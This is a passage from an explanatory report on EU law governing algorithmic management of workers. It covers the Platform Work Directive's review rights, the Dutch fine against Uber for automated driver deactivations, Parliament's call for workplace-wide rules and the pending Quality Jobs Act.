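Article 11 does not require the platform to reopen the account during the review, so the courier could lose two weeks' income before getting an answer. The deadline for reversing an unlawful decision is also two weeks, but it runs from the decision, not the request, so it could pass before the reply is due. The directive does not specify how carefully the human must examine the case before confirming the automated decision. It also does not prohibit suspension for low ratings, so a courier can lose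 the work even after receiving every explanation.

Platforms sometimes suspend workers wrongly. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third had lost access to an account through an algorithm at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

A European case resembles the courier's. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human involvement. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case. Uber's conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

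The Dutch authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive goes further because its rights to reasons and review also apply when software only supports a human decision. Data protection authorities will enforce Articles 7 to 11 where they concern personal data, and the upper limit on fines is the same as under the GDPR.

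### The platforms' objections

Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The company also said that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority answered that a human should have reviewed the decisions before they took effect. The directive settles the question of timing for suspensions, but platforms and regulators can still disagree about what counts as a real human decision.

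Platforms also promise flexibility. Simet and Bacciarelli reply that this often hides low pay and insecurity, and cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. This is a good argument about pay, but it does not prove that couriers would prefer fixed shifts. A better answer is that most of the chapter on algorithmic management also covers the self-employed, so a courier can choose when to work and still receive reasons for a suspension. Gualmini likewise said in the European Parliament's *Platform Work* that the directive would protect "true self-employment". She described the lobbying against it as "extremely intense".

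### National law at the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that only four did so in time. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, listed them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and reported that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had rules on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania.

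They also found that eight governments, including those of Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher had noted a month earlier, in *Employees without Employers* (2026), that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had called for one. France was working on a draft but had announced that it would be late.

The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains its rules. A courier in Berlin can still rely on the GDPR and existing German labour law, but not on the new two-week review. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take governments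 to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in putting a directive on whistleblowers into national law.

Unions also warned that some countries planned to weaken existing labour law, Stawiska reported. Article 26 prohibits governments from using the directive as a reason to reduce platform workers' current protection, but allows them to adopt stronger rules.

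## The call for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces

The Platform Work Directive leaves out ordinary warehouses, shops and offices, where far more people work. The S&D Group had wanted a law for those workplaces since the AI Act deal. In the group's December 2023 statement, Benifei said that the use of AI at work "cannot be fully addressed in the AI Act" and called for EU legislation specific to the workplace. Three months later he told Baccini that a directive might contain stricter obligations to involve the social partners, along with safety and mandatory training.

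A year before Benifei's statement, the ETUC (2022) had already adopted a resolution calling for a directive on algorithmic systems at work.

### Market law and labour law

Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and that basis limits what the law can do. The EU based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows it to align national rules so that companies can sell the same product in every member state. That article excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons. Article 153 is the basis for labour law and allows directives that set minimum standards, which member states may exceed, for working conditions, health and safety, and the information and consultation of workers. It does not cover pay, the right of association or the right to strike.

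Benifei made a version of this argument when he told Baccini that a regulation could not govern everything at work because the EU lacks full competence over labour. The ETUC had concluded that the AI Act was unsuitable for protecting workers because of its legal basis and weak protections.

The argument is sound, but it does not fully explain why the consultation duty disappeared from the AI Act. Parliament had voted for that duty in a law with the same legal basis, and the duty to inform workers remained after the trilogue. Dropping consultation was therefore at least partly a political choice.

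Another advantage of a labour law is that it can regulate what employers do with software regardless of how the software works. The ETUC wanted the directive to cover systems "with and without AI" and gave the warehouses of big online retailers as an example. Employers would have to assess a system's effects together with workers' representatives before installing it, and pay for outside experts to advise them. They could use monitoring systems only if they had a justified interest and a collective or company agreement allowed it. The ETUC also wanted to protect managers who decide against the software's recommendation.

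### From "directive" to "proposal"

Parliament cannot propose laws, but under Article 225 TFEU it can use a legislative-initiative report to ask the Commission to propose one. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted the report on algorithmic management, and Marc Angel negotiated for the S&D Group.

In July 2025, Buła's draft explicitly called for a directive, and all the groups in the employment committee supported some form of regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. Buła warned that an algorithm could increasingly decide "who stays on the payroll", but denied that the report expressed mistrust of technology. The version the committee adopted on 11 November, by 41 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, called for a "legislative proposal". Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, urged MEPs to reject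 the report in the plenary vote.

They passed it on 17 December, but only after the EPP had secured an amendment deleting the word "legislative", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* explained in a correction to its own earlier story. The final vote was 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* breaks it down by group:

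| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 160 | 9 | 0 |
| S&D | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 52 | 10 | 5 |
| Greens/EFA | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 4 | 11 | 58 |
| Patriots for Europe | 1 | 9 | 67 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Non-attached | 19 | 3 | 3 |

A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, which is 361 of 720. Without the EPP's votes, the resolution would have had 291 votes. The S&D Group therefore could not have passed it with only the liberals, the Greens and the Left, which gave the EPP considerable influence over the wording. The EPP also needed the S&D Group, without whose votes the total would have been 326.

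The deletion mattered more politically than legally. The resolution does not bind the Commission with or without the word. Parliament still named Article 153(2)(b), which provides for directives, as a legal basis, and the annex still lists prohibitions and duties that voluntary guidance could not impose. Parliament's research service also described the resolution as a call for a directive (Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*). But the Commission was divided over binding rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, judged the ambiguous text unlikely to break the deadlock.

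### The rules Parliament recommended

The European Parliament wants the rules to apply to every worker and employer in the EU, according to the annex to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Parliament took its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, so the rules could also cover software that does not count as AI.

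Parliament's most important recommendation is for the law to make clear that employers must consult workers' representatives under Directive 2002/14/EC about any new or updated algorithmic management system that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. Consultation under that directive must aim at an agreement, so Parliament would regain what it had lost in the AI Act, though the exemptions for small firms would still apply.

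Employers would also have to explain in writing what their systems are for, which decisions they make or support, what data they use and how they affect working conditions. Job applicants would receive information about automated decisions when they apply. Parliament asked only for a general description of how the systems work, which is less than platforms have to disclose.

Only a human could hire or dismiss someone, decide whether to renew a contract, change someone's pay or take disciplinary action. Workers could ask for an explanation of other important decisions, such as those on their shifts, that software had taken or substantially supported. They could also ask for a review if they thought a decision infringed their rights. Parliament set no deadline for the review, whereas platforms have two weeks. Workers' representatives could request a review of a whole system if they had good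 reason to suspect discrimination or a danger to health. Labour inspectorates would supervise employers, and workers who went to court would have access to evidence.

The recommended bans go further than either existing law, and some are too broad to enact as written. Parliament wants to prohibit any processing of biometric data or of data on workers' emotional or neurological states or cognitive activity. The ban would also cover location tracking outside working hours, predictions of whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union, and all the sensitive categories of data listed in the GDPR. Those categories include health and union membership, and Parliament provided no exception for them. Read literally, the ban would stop an employer from keeping a sick note, deducting union dues from wages or installing a fingerprint lock. Parliament can hardly have intended this, and the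 Commission would have to add exceptions.

### A shift scheduler built on fixed rules

A hypothetical warehouse shows what the recommendations would add. It employs 300 pickers on variable hours, and a program draws up the rota each week using rules the manager typed in. Pickers who averaged at least 120 items an hour get first choice of shifts. Anyone who refused an extra shift in the past month chooses last.

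The AI Act probably does not apply to this program. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not require the manager to tell the pickers about the program, even after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. If the vendor replaced the rules with a model that had learned from past data whom to schedule, the program would count as AI and probably be high-risk, although the pickers might not notice any difference.

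The pickers already have some protection. The GDPR requires the company to tell them how it uses their data, and restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Safety law requires the company to protect their health. But neither law gives the pickers' representatives a general say on whether 120 items an hour is a reasonable target, or whether refusing an extra shift should count against anyone.

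Under Parliament's recommendations, the company would have to inform the pickers and consult their representatives before introducing the program, because it affects working time. Raising the target to 140 items would probably require another consultation, since the recommendations also cover updates. The company would have to assess whether the target encourages people to work at a pace that injures them. A picker who kept getting night shifts could ask the company for an explanation.

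The program could still draw up the rota without a manager approving each shift, because scheduling is not on the list of decisions reserved for humans. The pickers could argue that fewer hours amount to a change in pay, which is on the list, but Parliament did not address this. The representatives could not veto the program, so if talks failed, the company could introduce it with the same two rules.

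### The employers' objections and the evidence

Employers' organisations see little need for more legislation. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, their main EU federation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök writes for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise that the EU should focus on simplification and respect national labour market models. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that includes employers and unions, was also divided. It called for an EU legal instrument on AI at work, but its employers' group tabled a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, according to the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*.

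It is hard to argue that existing law is sufficient for programs like the warehouse scheduler. Pape notes that even where the GDPR applies, it leaves room for interpretation on which kinds of employee monitoring are lawful. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) adds that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or put excessive pressure on staff. Employers can argue more convincingly that national governments can fill these gaps, since both the GDPR and the AI Act allow stricter rules for the workplace. But workers' protection would then depend on where they live, and Parliament wants a common minimum to prevent that.

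The number of people this affects is hard to estimate, partly because some surveys count workers and others count firms. A firm with 20 employees counts as much as one with 20,000 in an unweighted survey of firms, and a firm that monitors one department counts as a user even if most of its staff never encounter the software.

| What the survey or study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| **Workers** | |
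| EU workers whose performance a computer program monitors (2024) | 26.5% |
| EU workers who receive tasks through a computer system (2024) | 27.4% |
| **Firms** | |
| EU companies using at least one form of algorithmic management (various estimates) | 25% to 80% |
| European companies using it to evaluate staff (OECD, 2025) | 35% |
| Small and mid-sized EU companies using AI or algorithmic management (October 2026) | 42% |

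The worker figures come from the European Working Conditions Survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. The European Parliament cited them in its resolution, along with the estimates for 2025 and earlier. The lowest estimate for firms comes from a Commission study, which put the share at over a quarter. Experts surveyed for that study thought algorithmic management would most likely grow by 3% to 6% a year over the next decade. The wide range, from 25% to 80%, suggests that researchers disagree about what counts as algorithmic management, for instance whether an ordinary rota program does.

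The 42% figure comes from a Eurobarometer survey and includes firms that use AI, so it does not measure algorithmic management alone. Aloisi and De Stefano also report that 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses, but they do not specify whether this is 36% of all the firms or only of the users. If it is only of the users, the share of all firms would be about 15%. The worker figures are better evidence for a law that goes beyond platforms, because about a quarter of workers already have software monitoring their performance and most of them cannot be platform workers.

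The evidence that algorithmic management harms workers is weaker than the evidence that employers use it. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Eurofound associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This does not prove that the monitoring causes these problems, because employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work. The association still justifies assessing health risks before introducing a system, as Parliament recommended. Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian S&D member, is leading Parliament's work on a separate legislative-initiative report on stress and mental health at work.

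Managers have doubts as well. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in countries including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. Parliament's resolution cites the survey, in which 60% thought algorithmic management improved their own decisions but nearly two-thirds had concerns about the tools they used. These concerns included unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%) and difficulty following the software's logic (27%). A manager who cannot follow a recommendation cannot easily review it, so these answers support Parliament's demand that reviewers have the necessary training and authority.

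Employers and workers also disagree about whether staff are informed about digital technologies at work. In an earlier Eurobarometer survey, more than half of employers and managers said they had informed staff, while less than half of people in employment said their employer had done so. Only 18% of those in employment had received a detailed explanation. In the same survey, 62% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 77% wanted workers to be involved in designing and adapting the technology.

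Parliament noted that 64% of small and medium-sized firms consider regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens their biggest problem. That figure concerns regulation in general and doesn't measure what these rules would cost. Parliament asked the Commission to estimate that cost before proposing anything, through an impact assessment with additional tests for competitiveness and small firms. Consulting staff and documenting systems would certainly take time, and small firms would spend more time per employee.

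An OECD experiment in three German firms is the best evidence against the claim that consulting workers slows innovation. Aloisi and De Stefano report that consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and German works councils already have unusually strong rights over technology that monitors staff, so managers there are used to negotiating. The experiment therefore does not show that a legal duty to consult would have the same effect in a country without works councils.

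### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission had begun preparing its own initiative before Parliament voted. On 4 December 2025 it presented a Quality Jobs Roadmap and started consulting the social partners on a future Quality Jobs Act, which could become one law or a package of legislative and non-legislative measures, according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*. In a statement on the industriAll Europe website after the vote, the ETUC called for the act to include binding legislation on AI at work.

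In its reply to Parliament on 10 March 2026, the Commission repeated its general commitment to answer such resolutions "with a legislative act", but only after considering proportionality and the results of the consultation. It wanted to focus on enforcing and clarifying existing law, with "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quoted a parliamentary source who called this "real doublespeak". The Commission also conceded that existing law covers algorithmic management only in part, because the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI.

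The European Commission was more specific in July. It was considering action to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring, according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). This was one of five areas in the consultation, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The consultation closed on 28 September. According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it was still undecided in August whether a single directive would cover every area.

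The Commission had not published the proposal by 3 December 2026. Mînzatu had hoped that it would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, early that month, but Finunions, which represents Finnish unions in Brussels, gave the expected date as 15 December in *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026).

The call for a law on algorithmic management also competes with other union demands. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and the food industry rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. According to EFBWW, the builders' and woodworkers' federation, the workers' three European federations wanted limits on subcontracting, rules for labour intermediaries and more inspections. EFBWW reported that they would judge the act by whether it included binding rules on subcontracting and intermediaries. Their list of demands did not mention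 algorithms.

Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on any directive, and governments would then need time to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took almost five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, new EU rules might not require the warehouse to consult anyone about its scheduler until late 2031.
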